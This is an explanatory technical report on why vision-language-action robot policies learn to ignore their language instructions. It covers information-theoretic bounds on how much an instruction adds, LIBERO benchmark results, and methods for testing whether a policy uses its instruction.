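# Why instruction-conditioned policies learn to ignore their instructions

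## What does it mean for a policy to ignore its instruction?

An instruction-conditioned policy is a program, nowadays a neural network, that decides what to do next based on what it observes and an instruction that says what someone wants. Robot arms, self-driving cars and chat assistants all run on such policies, and many of them learn to act mostly on what they observe. Suppose a robot arm in a kitchen learned only from recordings in which a person put the bowl in the drawer and the accompanying instruction asked for the drawer. Someone now tells the robot to put the bowl on the stove, and it puts the bowl in the drawer, even though the stove is within reach and the arm is capable of the movement.

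The kitchen example is an illustration, but researchers have documented similar cases. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) left the objects on a simulated table in place and changed only the destination in the instruction, for instance from the plate to the stove. The policy they tested, π0.5, completed 93.8% of the standard tasks but failed all 260 attempts at thirteen tasks with a new destination. In an experiment from *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a robot had learned to put a particular fruit on a plate. When the experimenters replaced that fruit's name in the instruction with the name of another fruit in view, the arm still went for the original fruit in all ten episodes.

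### The parts of a policy

A policy maps what an agent receives to what it does next. p(a | o, l) is the probability that the agent takes action a, given observation o and instruction l. The observation is everything the policy receives except the instruction, such as camera images, speed or joint angles, and often recent history. In driving, people usually call the instruction a command. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues added one in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) because a picture of an intersection doesn't show which way the passenger wants to go.

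Most of these policies learn by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning from an expert's recordings. Each training example i holds an observation, an instruction and the action the expert took. Training adjusts the network π to make this sum small:

Σᵢ loss( π(oᵢ, lᵢ), aᵢ )

The loss measures how far the network's action is from the expert's. It has no term for whether the network used the instruction lᵢ to choose its action.

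In robotics, the policy is now often a vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers build one by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned to connect images with text, and training it further on robot recordings until it outputs movements. OpenVLA, an open-source example, outputs actions as tokens from its language model's vocabulary. Other designs pass the model's internal representations to a separate network, called the action expert, which produces a short sequence of continuous movements. Developers hope that either design will let the robot keep the original model's understanding of language. A VLA that puts the bowl in the wrong place was therefore built from a model whose training data included the word "stove" many times.

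A task cue is a feature of the observation that correlates with the instruction in training but does not state what anyone wants. A shortcut is a rule that uses the cue in place of the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) splits the observation into a part u that the robot needs in order to move correctly and a cue z that is irrelevant to the task. The intended policy is p(a | u, l), where l is the instruction, and the shortcut policy is p(a | u, z). In one set-up, a simulated robot places a cube on a mat to its left or its right. Every left-hand demonstration has a brown background and every right-hand one has a white background, so the two policies behave identically on the training data. They behave differently only when the pairing is reversed, such as when someone asks for the left mat in front of a white background.

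In most kitchens, u and z are harder to separate than in theory. The drawer's position is a cue that this is a drawer kitchen, but the arm also needs to see that position to reach the drawer, so blanking out the cue would remove necessary information too.

A language model roughly fits the same description. Its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a reply is a long run of such actions. Its input is all the text so far, which includes an instruction, such as "reply with the final number only". The rest, such as a maths problem, a pasted document or earlier turns of the conversation, serves as the observation. The fit is only rough because the instruction and the observation are both text, and where one ends and the other begins is partly a matter of interpretation. Pretraining is behaviour cloning with human writers as the experts, and it gives the model habits about what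 usually follows a given kind of text. Post-training, the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn the model into an assistant, changes those habits and adds new ones. Worked steps usually follow a maths problem. A model that writes them out when told to give only the final number has done what the robot did with the bowl, because it gave the usual response to that kind of input and the instruction didn't change it.

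### Four failures that look alike

Watching the policy put the bowl in the drawer isn't enough to tell what went wrong. The policy may not use its instruction at all. It may also use the instruction but misunderstand it, understand it but lack the skill to carry it out, or set it aside to follow a higher-priority rule.

A policy ignores its instruction if it would act the same way whatever it was asked to do. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a set of stress tests for robot policies, testers replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, and the robot still picked up the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket, as it had in training. The network may still register an instruction that doesn't control the policy's actions. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues asked four robot policies for a different object in a familiar simulated scene. The policies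 went for the old object in between 86.5% and 98.3% of trials, yet linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, could recover the new object's name with high accuracy.

Misunderstanding an instruction is nearly the opposite of ignoring it, because the words still affect the policy's actions, but in the wrong way. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, reworded OpenVLA's instructions while trying to keep their meaning, and its success on one set of tasks fell from 85.6% to 47.6%. The same policy needed its instruction for nearly all of its success. Rewording reduced the success of two stronger policies only on tasks where they also depended on the instruction. So a policy unaffected by rewording may be ignoring its instruction rather than understanding it well.

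*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports a subtler failure. When told to fetch an object, policies in the π family, which includes π0.5, went to where that object had been in training, whether or not it was still there. The arm went to the wrong place, as in the kitchen, but it chose that place based on the instruction. In Jiang and colleagues' trials, however, π0.5 followed the scene rather than the instruction. A claim that a policy ignores its instruction should therefore refer to a particular trained policy in a particular test, not to every policy with the same model name.

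A policy can also follow its instruction but lack the skill to finish the task. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often the gripper touched the requested object and how often the robot completed the task. In one experiment, they removed the object used in the trained task so that the arm couldn't go to it instead. The policy π0 then touched the right object in 92.7% of trials and completed the task in 51.1%. Most of that gap looks like clumsiness, which more practice at the movement would help with. That practice would do little for a policy that never went to the right object.

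Unlike the other ways of ignoring an instruction, overriding it can be correct behaviour. A car told to turn left waits while a pedestrian crosses. An assistant declines a user's request because the company that deployed it has forbidden the subject. A kitchen robot would be acting reasonably if it kept the bowl off the stove because the burner was lit. In each case the policy takes the instruction into account, but a competing reason outweighs it. Once that reason goes away, the policy follows the instruction, as the car does when it turns after the pedestrian has crossed.

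A policy ignores its instruction only if its actions do not depend on it. This can be a matter of degree, and it can vary between parts of the instruction. Hou and Zhao's policy never adapted to a new destination, but when they changed the object to pick up, its success ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the task.

### How much an instruction adds, in bits

The standard measure of how much a policy's behavior depends on its instruction uses entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, because one yes-or-no answer is enough to tell you the result. A flip of a two-headed coin has none. If a coin comes up heads nine times in ten, a flip has about 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right.

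Now let a fair coin choose the instruction. In a single kitchen, heads means "drawer" and tails means "stove", and a person does as the coin demands. An onlooker who sees the kitchen but has not heard the instruction is one bit unsure about what the person will do. Once the onlooker hears it, no uncertainty is left. That drop of one bit is the conditional mutual information between action and instruction, given the observation:

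I(a; l | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | o, l)

Here H(a | o) is the entropy of the action given the observation, and H(a | o, l) is its entropy given both the observation and the instruction.

Now suppose the coin picks between two kitchens, a blue one where people only use the drawer and a white one where they only use the stove. Instruction and action still match perfectly, so someone who heard only the instruction could name the action. But someone who can see the kitchen already knows the action, so the instruction adds zero bits of information. If people in the blue kitchen used the drawer nine times in ten and the stove otherwise, the instruction would add 0.47 bits there.

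An instruction can add no more information than the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) writes this limit as H(l | o) and argues that most robot data resemble the two kitchens, since operators tend to repeat one task in one fixed scene. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) states the same condition without the algebra, saying that a policy needs language only when the observation does not determine the goal.

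The same measure works if we replace the human demonstrator with the trained policy. We put the policy in the blue kitchen, toss the coin for its instruction and record what it does. A policy that obeys scores one bit and a policy that always uses the drawer scores zero, so a score of zero gives us a sharp definition of ignoring the instruction. But a policy that went to the stove whenever it heard "drawer", and to the drawer whenever it heard "stove", would also score one bit. The score measures whether the policy's actions depend on the instruction, not whether they follow it, so a tester has to look at success as well.

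### LIBERO

Much of the evidence about robots comes from one simulated benchmark, *LIBERO*, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally built to study how a robot carries knowledge from one task to the next. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm. Work on VLAs mostly uses 40 of these tasks, in four suites of ten. *From Noise to Intent* (2026) and *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) list the instructions, some of which this report quotes.

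| Suite | What differs between its ten tasks | Example | Does the first image give the task away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls goes on the plate | The black bowl "on the ramekin" | Yes |
| Object | Which grocery item goes in the basket | "pick up the milk and place it in the basket" | Yes |
| Goal | What to do with the same objects in the same places | "Put the bowl on the stove" | No |
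| Long | Longer chores, most with two steps | "Put both moka pots on the stove" | Mostly |

The last column needs careful reading. Each Object scene holds six objects, as Jiang and colleagues describe, and nothing in the scene shows that the robot should fetch the milk. A person seeing the picture for the first time could only guess. A policy can infer the task from the picture because, in the training data, this layout always came with this request. The same is true of Spatial, where two identical bowls are in view but the request for a given arrangement is always for the same one.

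Goal is different because its ten tasks share one scene. They include putting the bowl on the stove and opening the top drawer to put the bowl inside. With ten equally common tasks, the first image leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about the instruction, compared with practically none in Spatial and Object. Consistent with this, Lian and colleagues found that policies given only images stayed within about eight points of the full model on the other three suites but dropped to chance on Goal. Even in Goal, the uncertainty does not last for the whole episode, because a gripper already halfway to the wine bottle is a cue to the task.

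Each task also has one fixed instruction. Li and colleagues point out that the public policies for a suite are trained and tested on exactly the same ten sentences. A policy can therefore treat the sentence as a label. When Liu and colleagues replaced the language embeddings on Long with embeddings of strings such as "Task 5", they found no statistically significant difference in performance. To do well on Goal, a policy has to tell ten strings apart, so a high score there is evidence that it uses its instruction, but not that it understands English.

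## How can a policy ignore its instruction and still fit its training data?

Behaviour cloning trains a policy only to predict the expert's actions, so the policy learns to use its instruction only as far as the instruction improves those predictions. In many robot datasets, the instruction hardly improves them. It follows from the definition of entropy that the improvement can be at most H(l | o), the entropy of the instruction given the observation.

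### What reading the instruction can save

Log loss scores a policy by the probability it gave to the expert's action. If that probability is q, the loss is log₂(1/q) bits. The loss is zero when q is 1, one bit when q is 1/2, and 4.3 bits when q is 1/20. OpenVLA trains on this loss, predicting one of 256 possible tokens for each dimension of movement.

A policy that can't see the instruction does best by predicting the observation-only prior, p(a | o), which is the mix of actions the data contain for that observation. Its average loss is then H(a | o). A policy that also reads the instruction can get down to H(a | o, l). So the most that reading can save is

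H(a | o) − H(a | o, l) = I(a; l | o)

This is the conditional mutual information again, now measured as loss. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) supports using log loss here. It proves that when there are three or more possible outcomes, any loss that meets one mild consistency condition gives extra information the same value as log loss does, up to a constant factor.

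To get the limit, add up the uncertainty about the action and the instruction together. The order doesn't matter, so

H(a | o) + H(l | o, a) = H(l | o) + H(a | o, l)

and moving two terms across gives

I(a; l | o) = H(l | o) − H(l | o, a) ≤ H(l | o)

The last step holds because H(l | o, a), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing both scene and action, can't be negative. If the scene predicts the instruction, H(l | o) is close to zero, so using the instruction can lower the training loss only slightly.

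Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, applied this to robots. They assume that most camera frames are compatible with only one instruction in the dataset, so that H(l | o) is no more than some small number ε. Write L(o, l) for the best loss with the instruction and L(o) for the best loss without it. Then

L(o, l) ≤ L(o) ≤ L(o, l) + ε

A policy that never sees an instruction can therefore come within ε of the best possible loss. *APT* (2026) gives the same derivation.

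Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to an imbalance between the many frames in a recording and its single instruction. That can't be the whole cause, because every LIBERO recording pairs one sentence with many frames, even in the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't determine the task. The deciding factor is whether recordings with different instructions contain frames that look alike. Xu and colleagues assume that they rarely do, and the bound depends only on that assumption.

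### A worked example

Suppose a dataset holds 100 demonstrations from one kitchen. In 95 of them the instruction was to put the bowl in the drawer, and in the other five it was to put the bowl on the stove. Then

H(l | o) = 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.286 bits

An even split between drawer and stove demonstrations would have given 1 bit. The 0.286 bits is an average over very unequal losses. At the moment of choice, a policy without the instruction gives the drawer a 95% probability, so it loses 0.07 bits on each drawer demonstration and 4.3 bits on each stove demonstration. The average is low because there are only five stove demonstrations.

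Most steps don't involve a choice between tasks. The arm reaches for the bowl in the same way whatever the instruction, and once it is moving towards the drawer, its direction shows which task it is doing. If the instruction matters at one step in 50, the average saving is 0.286 / 50, or about 0.006 bits per step. Longer recordings don't help, because for a policy that sees everything that has happened so far, the savings over an episode add up to no more than H(l | o) for the first image.

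| Split between the two instructions | H(l \| o), bits | Saving per step, if one step in 50 matters | Success of a policy that always does the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 1.000 | 0.020 | 50% |
| 80 to 20 | 0.722 | 0.014 | 80% |
| 95 to 5 | 0.286 | 0.006 | 95% |
| 99 to 1 | 0.081 | 0.002 | 99% |

The last column assumes that the test has the same mix of requests as the training data. With 95 drawer requests in 100, a policy that always uses the drawer scores 95% but fails every time someone asks for the stove. A developer who watched only average loss and average success could easily miss this failure.

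A policy can still learn to use an instruction that reduces its training loss only slightly. In LIBERO Goal, the instruction provides about 3.3 bits, or 0.03 bits per step over a 100-step episode, and ordinary policies learn to use it well enough to complete more than 95% of the tasks. The example shows how little the training loss increases when a policy ignores the instruction, but it doesn't give a threshold below which a network stops using the instruction.

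Many robot policies don't use log loss. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, minimises the absolute error of its movements, and the π policies use flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement and trains on a squared error. These losses aren't measured in bits, but the instruction similarly reduces them less when the observation makes one instruction much more likely. If the drawer and the stove are a distance D apart, the best single guess without the instruction has an average squared error of 0.25 D² for an even split and 0.0475 D² for a 95 to 5 split. If the observation fully determines the instruction, reading the instruction can't lower the best achievable loss of any kind, because it adds no information.

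### Policies trained without instructions

The bound suggests that a policy trained without instructions should do almost as well as one trained with them where the scene reveals the task, and badly where it doesn't. Lian and colleagues tested this in three settings to motivate LangForce, their training method. They trained a policy built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on images alone. The table compares its success rates with those of the same design trained with instructions.

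| Test | Images only | Images and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| SimplerEnv, 4 tasks | near 0% | 55.2% |

RoboCasa is a simulated kitchen where a humanoid robot does tasks such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it. The average gap of about three points between training with and without instructions is small compared with the differences between designs. Of four policies built on Qwen3-VL and trained with instructions, two scored lower than the images-only policy. But the gap varied widely by task. The images-only policy did better on ten of the 24 tasks, including putting a bottle in a cabinet (70% against 46%), and far worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%). Each task had only 50 trials,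 so some of this variation is noise. Trial noise is unlikely to explain a 34-point gap, which suggests that instructions did matter for some tasks, unless two training runs can differ that much by themselves.

LIBERO fits the prediction more cleanly. The images-only policy learned all four suites together, and only on Goal did the missing instruction ruin it.

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* reports the same pattern for a policy with 49 million parameters instead of several billion. Removing its language input cut success on Goal from 95.8% to 9.2% but lowered success by at most 11.2 points on any other suite. The paper also reports how often a classifier could identify the task from the policy's visual features in the first frame. Without language, the classifier was right 8.6% of the time on Goal. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of fifty two-armed tasks, it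 was right at least 99.9% of the time.

That accuracy puts an upper limit on H(l | o) through Fano's inequality, which converts a classifier's error rate into a bound on entropy. With fifty equally common tasks and an error rate of 0.08%, the scene leaves at most about 0.014 bits of uncertainty about the instruction, out of a possible 5.6. An ideal policy in RoboTwin would therefore gain almost nothing from reading the instruction. The actual policy did slightly better without instructions. Its success rate rose from 75.8% to 78.5% in the standard scenes and from 73.4% to 76.1% in scenes with randomised appearance. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the improvement may not be real, but there is no sign of a loss.

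Lian and colleagues also tried to measure H(l | o) for LIBERO Goal by checking how well each trained model could predict the instruction's text from the images. The loss was 8.51 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for the ordinary policy and 9.47 for the LangForce policy, and they interpret the lower figure as overconfidence about the task. But these losses give no useful estimate of how much the scene reveals about the instruction. With ten equally common instructions, a whole instruction carries at most 2.3 nats, so a loss of 8.5 nats per token mostly shows that the model had become very poor at predicting text.

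### What the SimplerEnv result shows

The remaining experiment used recordings of real robots from two large, varied collections, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. During training, the images-only policy reached an action loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy with instructions. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable and conclude that even varied data contain visual shortcuts. But 0.13 is about 60% higher than 0.08, and if part of each loss comes from unpredictable variation in how people moved the robot, the rest differs by an even larger factor. The bound in bits also doesn't determine how large a gap to expect, because this is a flow-matching loss.

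Another problem with using training loss as evidence is that camera images are so detailed that hardly any two are identical, so a large enough network could lower its loss by memorising individual recordings. It would not need to learn any general rule about which scenes go with which tasks. Loss on recordings held out from training would help to distinguish memorisation from learning such a rule.

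Lian and colleagues then tested both policies in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training footage, on tasks such as putting a spoon on a towel. The images-only policy almost never succeeded, and they treat this as the key evidence for the shortcut.

A simpler explanation is that the images-only policy could infer its task only from cues in the picture. If the simulator's unfamiliar look removed those cues, the policy would fail for lack of information even if its motor skills had carried over perfectly. The new images might also have disrupted its movements. A success rate near zero is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to watch whether the arm competently picked up the wrong object or just flailed.

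The other policy's score is more informative, and it is evidence against the claim that ordinary training produces a policy that ignores its instruction. That policy had the same design and succeeded 55.2% of the time in the same unfamiliar simulator. If it had learned to use only the images, it should have failed as well. It probably got some information about the task from the instruction. Giving it a wrong instruction in SimplerEnv would show whether it did.

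### Not needed, but sometimes used

Training a policy without instructions shows whether the data and the test require them. To find out whether a policy trained with instructions uses them, one has to test that policy directly.

Policies trained on the same demonstrations can differ in whether they depend on the instruction. In LIBERO Object's demonstrations, the scene and the instruction always agree, and an images-only policy completes 99.6% of the tasks, so the instruction isn't needed. Li and colleagues took policies trained on these demonstrations with instructions and gave them the instruction for a different task. OpenVLA's success on the original task fell from 87.6% to 1.2%, which shows that it had come to depend on the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT had not, since its success fell only from 98.0% to 96.4%. OpenVLA-OFT also has a wrist camera and readings of the robot's own position,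 which OpenVLA lacks, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar result for π0. When testers replaced every instruction with one generic command, such as "do something", π0 completed 43.4% of the Object tasks and 29.2% of the Spatial ones. Lian and colleagues' policy, which had never seen an instruction, completed 99.6% and 90.2%. An unfamiliar phrase may itself disrupt a policy, so the drop probably overstates how much π0 had relied on the content of its instructions. But the choice of phrase would not have affected a policy that had learned to ignore the text.

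Other policies do much better. In *DeRail* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate of 96.2% on Object and 77.4% on Long without its task-specific instructions, and LingBot-VA, a policy built around video prediction, had 82.6% on Spatial. On Goal, every policy in that test scored between 1.6% and 12.8%, about what we would expect from the bound. Some policies ignore their instructions on the other suites, where the bound allows it.

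### Two rules with the same loss

When the scene fully determines the instruction in a dataset, a policy can fit the data either by doing what the instruction asks or by doing what people always did in that scene. Both rules predict every recorded action equally well, so they have the same loss, and more training on the same data won't change that.

Lian and colleagues express the ordinary policy through Bayes' rule:

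p(a | o, l) = p(l | a, o) × p(a | o) / p(l | o)

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action a given an observation o and an instruction l is p(a | o, l) = p(a | o) p(l | a, o) / p(l | o). When the scene predicts the instruction, p(l | a, o) and p(l | o) are nearly equal and cancel, which leaves p(a | o). Some researchers conclude from this that the policy collapses into one that ignores language. The cancellation is correct for the combinations of scene and instruction that occur in the data. For a counterfactual instruction, such as a request for the stove in a kitchen where people only used the drawer, p(l | o) is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The data don't constrain what the policy does there, so a policy that goes to the stove could have the same training loss as one that ignores the instruction and goes to the drawer.

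So a dataset can have I(a; l | o) = 0 while a policy trained on it scores a full bit when an experimenter picks its instruction by coin toss. The bound shows that the training loss gives a network no incentive to learn a dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already captures. The network may learn one anyway, so the bound doesn't support Lian and colleagues' claim that the vanishing information prevents it.

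When the match between scene and instruction is close but imperfect, the loss slightly favours using the instruction. In the kitchen with 95 drawer requests, a policy that reads the instruction has a loss 0.286 bits lower at the moment of choice. The best achievable loss therefore can't explain why a network would settle on the scene. Xu and colleagues propose that training finds the policy that ignores the instruction because it is simpler, with one input fewer. *APT* adds that gradient descent favours the images-only solution when the action expert starts from random weights. Both are plausible claims about how networks learn, but neither follows from the inequality. Leaving out an input also doesn't always make a rule simpler, because the policy still has to work out the task. In LIBERO Object, it has to recognise which of ten arrangements of groceries is on the table instead of telling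 apart ten fixed sentences.

The bound also describes an ideal predictor, while a real network may use less of the information in a scene. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the difference with encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense, intercepted messages contain a great deal of information about an opponent's plans, but someone who can't decrypt them learns nothing. Likewise, a scene can determine the instruction through details that a particular network misses. That network would lower its loss by more than H(l | o) by reading the instruction. This may be part of why images-only policies lose several points on LIBERO Spatial, where the first image is enough to identify the task. In the study of compact policies, the classifier's accuracy without language closely tracked the policy's success on every suite, as one would expect if some failures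 began with a misread scene.

Which features a network extracts easily depends on its design and earlier training, so policies trained on identical data can learn different rules. Gerigk and colleagues found this when they trained several VLAs on the same two LIBERO tasks, with a different camera angle for each task. When given the camera angle of one task and the instruction for the other, π0 often performed the task that matched the camera angle, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did.

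## How can one tell whether a robot policy uses its instruction?

Researchers usually test a trained policy by changing the instruction, keeping the scene the same and counting successes. How to interpret the count depends on how the instruction was changed. For the policy trained on data from the kitchen where people always put the bowl in the drawer, there are four common tests.

| Test | Instruction | What counts as success | A policy that ignores instructions | A policy that follows them |
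|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank instruction | None | Bowl in the drawer | Succeeds | Has to guess |
| Paraphrase | "The drawer is where the bowl goes" | Bowl in the drawer | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Wrong instruction | "Put the bowl on the stove" | Bowl in the drawer | Succeeds | Fails |
| Changed goal | "Put the bowl on the stove" | Bowl on the stove | Fails | Succeeds, if it has the skill |

A policy that understands every rewording and one that ignores its instructions get the same score on paraphrases. The wrong-instruction and changed-goal tests can distinguish them. Both tests can use the same episodes, because the robot receives the same words and only the scoring differs. A tester who records the outcome, such as where a bowl ended up, can score each episode both ways and count how often the robot did neither task.

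### Removing the instruction

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten robot policies on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, changing one thing at a time, such as the camera angle, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction lowered success rates by an average of 25.3 percentage points. Only a new background had a smaller effect, and moving the camera had more than twice the effect. Rewording lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1% to 81.5%.

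Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for why OpenVLA-OFT's success fell only slightly when its instructions were rewritten: the policy might understand language well, pick out a few keywords, or hardly use the instruction. They thought the keyword explanation unlikely because some rewrites replaced the keywords with common-sense descriptions and still made almost no difference. They then ran the policy with an empty instruction. Its success on the Object suite hardly changed, so they concluded that it ignores language and behaves more like a vision-action model.

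Later tests support that conclusion for OpenVLA-OFT on Object, but even the figures in *LIBERO-Plus* show that it does not hold for VLAs in general. Rewording the instruction would not affect a policy that ignored it altogether, yet it lowered the success rates of all ten policies by at least 14 points, and base OpenVLA's fell from 76.5% to 26.8%.

When the instruction was blank, Fei and colleagues report a significant drop only on Long, which they attribute to longer tasks needing more guidance. This is odd because a policy without an instruction should complete only about one in ten Goal tasks, and the policies in *DeRail*, including OpenVLA-OFT, did about that badly. Either the description leaves out a drop on Goal, or the policies could identify the task from something other than the instruction.

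The results of a blank-instruction test are hard to interpret even when the experiment runs as planned. A policy that normally follows instructions might default to its usual task when the text is empty, so success doesn't show that it ignores instructions. Failure is also ambiguous, because an empty string, like any unfamiliar phrase, may disrupt the policy.

### Rewording the instruction

Rewording an instruction keeps the request intact, so a drop in success shows that the words affect what the policy does. The size of the drop depends heavily on the kind of rewording. Li and colleagues had a language model write paraphrases that kept every object and location. One paraphrase turned a request to put a bowl on the plate into a statement that the plate is where the bowl needs to go. On the Spatial suite, swapping in synonyms lowered base OpenVLA's success rate by 14.8 points, typing errors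 by 28.8 and restructuring the sentence by 48.0.

Some paraphrases change the task, which makes a drop in performance look worse than it is. Li or a co-author checked all 240 paraphrases used in the tests and judged that 78 of them changed the task, although they had passed a check by a second language model. Excluding those 78 changed none of the measured drops by much. On Goal, the paraphrases that changed the task lowered base OpenVLA's score by 55.8 points, compared with 31.8 for the faithful ones. This is some evidence that the policy responds to meaning as well as to unfamiliar wording, though it rests on one person's judgements.

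The same policy can also lose far more points on one set of paraphrases than on another. OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points on Goal in Li and colleagues' test, but they note that it lost about 33 points on LIBERO-Para, another paraphrase benchmark built on Goal. LIBERO-Para also varies the names of objects.

A small drop in score is the hardest result to interpret. Paraphrasing the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score on Spatial by one point, which could mean that the policy interpreted the paraphrases correctly or that it didn't need the instructions to do the tasks.

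### Giving a wrong instruction

To find out which, Li and colleagues ran the wrong-instruction test on all four suites, keeping the scene, the starting positions and the definition of success the same. Each wrong instruction came from another task in the same suite, so unlike an empty string it was ordinary English that the policy had seen during training. They summarise the result as the language share:

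language share = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

A policy's language share measures how much it relies on its instruction. It is the share of the policy's success that disappears when a wrong instruction replaces the right one. OpenVLA-OFT completed 96.8% of Spatial episodes with the right instruction and 74.4% with a wrong one, so its language share is (96.8 − 74.4) / 96.8, or 23%. The other 77% of its success remained even when the instruction asked for a different bowl.

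| Policy | Suite | Right instruction | Wrong instruction | Language share | Effect of a paraphrase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 85.6% | 2.4% | 97% | −38.0 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 87.6% | 1.2% | 99% | −15.6 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 76.0% | 0.0% | 100% | −36.8 |
| OpenVLA | Long | 55.0% | 0.0% | 100% | −19.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 96.8% | 74.4% | 23% | −1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.0% | 96.4% | 2% | −1.6 |
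| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100% | −10.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 95.0% | 87.0% | 8% | −3.0 |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 98.8% | 72.4% | 27% | −1.2 |
| π0.5 | Object | 98.0% | 32.0% | 67% | +1.0 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 97.2% | 0.0% | 100% | −7.2 |
| π0.5 | Long | 95.0% | 58.0% | 39% | −4.0 |

The share of a policy's success that depends on its instruction can vary widely across LIBERO's four suites, and an average over them hides this variation. For base OpenVLA, the share is close to 100% on every suite. For OpenVLA-OFT, it is 100% on Goal and 2% on Object. OpenVLA-OFT has a separately trained network for each suite, but the share also varies for π0.5, from 27% to 100%, even though π0.5 uses a single network for all four.

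The 100% on Goal is almost guaranteed for any policy that is good at the suite. The ten tasks share a scene, so such a policy, given the instruction for another Goal task, will do that other task and score about zero against the original goal. The zero does rule out a policy that ignores its instruction and always turns on the stove, which would have scored 10% because turning on the stove is one of the ten tasks.

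On Object, four of the ten wrong instructions name a grocery item that isn't on the table, so the robot couldn't have followed them. These four don't explain the result, because OpenVLA-OFT still completed the original task 96.0% of the time on the six tasks where it could have fetched the requested item. On Long, each task has its own scene, and the robot can't follow any of the wrong instructions. The 8% there therefore shows only how OpenVLA-OFT responds to impossible requests, usually by doing the familiar task, and not how it would respond to possible ones.

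The wrong-instruction scores also help interpret the paraphrase scores, because a paraphrase should do no more damage than an instruction for the wrong task. On Object, the wrong instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 1.6 points, so its tolerance of rewording there is almost no evidence of how well it understands English. Goal is more informative because base OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT both depended entirely on the instruction there. Base OpenVLA lost 48% of its success when the instruction was paraphrased, and OpenVLA-OFT lost 10%, so OpenVLA-OFT was using the instruction and handling most rewordings. π0.5 did the same on Object, where its language share was 67% and paraphrases made no measurable difference.

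### When a wrong instruction misleads

Li and colleagues call the language share an upper bound on how much of the score requires reading the instruction, because a wrong instruction can send the robot somewhere else in addition to withholding the right instruction. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) help to show how large this effect is. They translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages, including Chinese, Arabic and French, and gave them to OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

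On Goal, success fell from about 98% to between 6.4% and 16.8%, depending on the policy and language. That is close to the 10% expected without an instruction, so the translations seem to have conveyed very little. They can serve as instructions that the policy can't read, for a rough comparison with the wrong English instructions.

| Policy and suite | Right English instruction | Wrong English instruction | Translations |
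|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 96.8% | 74.4% | 49.2% to 64.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 98.0% | 96.4% | 73.2% to 97.8% |
| π0.5, Spatial | 98.8% | 72.4% | 67.8% to 75.4% |
| π0.5, Object | 98.0% | 32.0% | 67.8% to 80.8% |

The English scores come from Li and colleagues and the translated ones from Dong and colleagues, so small differences mean little, but two of the differences are large. On Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT did worse with a correct instruction in a foreign language than with a wrong one in English. The unfamiliar text must have disrupted the model in some way beyond hiding the task, which is a reason to distrust blank and nonsense instructions as tests.

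The difference is reversed for π0.5 on Object. Text it couldn't read lowered its score by 18 to 31 points, while a wrong English instruction lowered it by 66. Much of its 67% language share therefore seems to come from the wrong instruction leading it away from the original object. This makes the share a poor estimate of how much π0.5 needs the instruction on Object, but it is still good evidence that π0.5 uses the instruction, since a wrong instruction wouldn't mislead a policy that ignored it.

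A high language share doesn't show that the policy followed the wrong instruction. Base OpenVLA completed the original Object task 1.2% of the time under a wrong instruction, which gives a share of 99%. The share would be the same whether the policy fetched the other item or hovered over the table until time ran out. To distinguish these cases, a tester has to check whether the policy reached the new goal.

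### Changing the goal, and the fault in LIBERO-PRO

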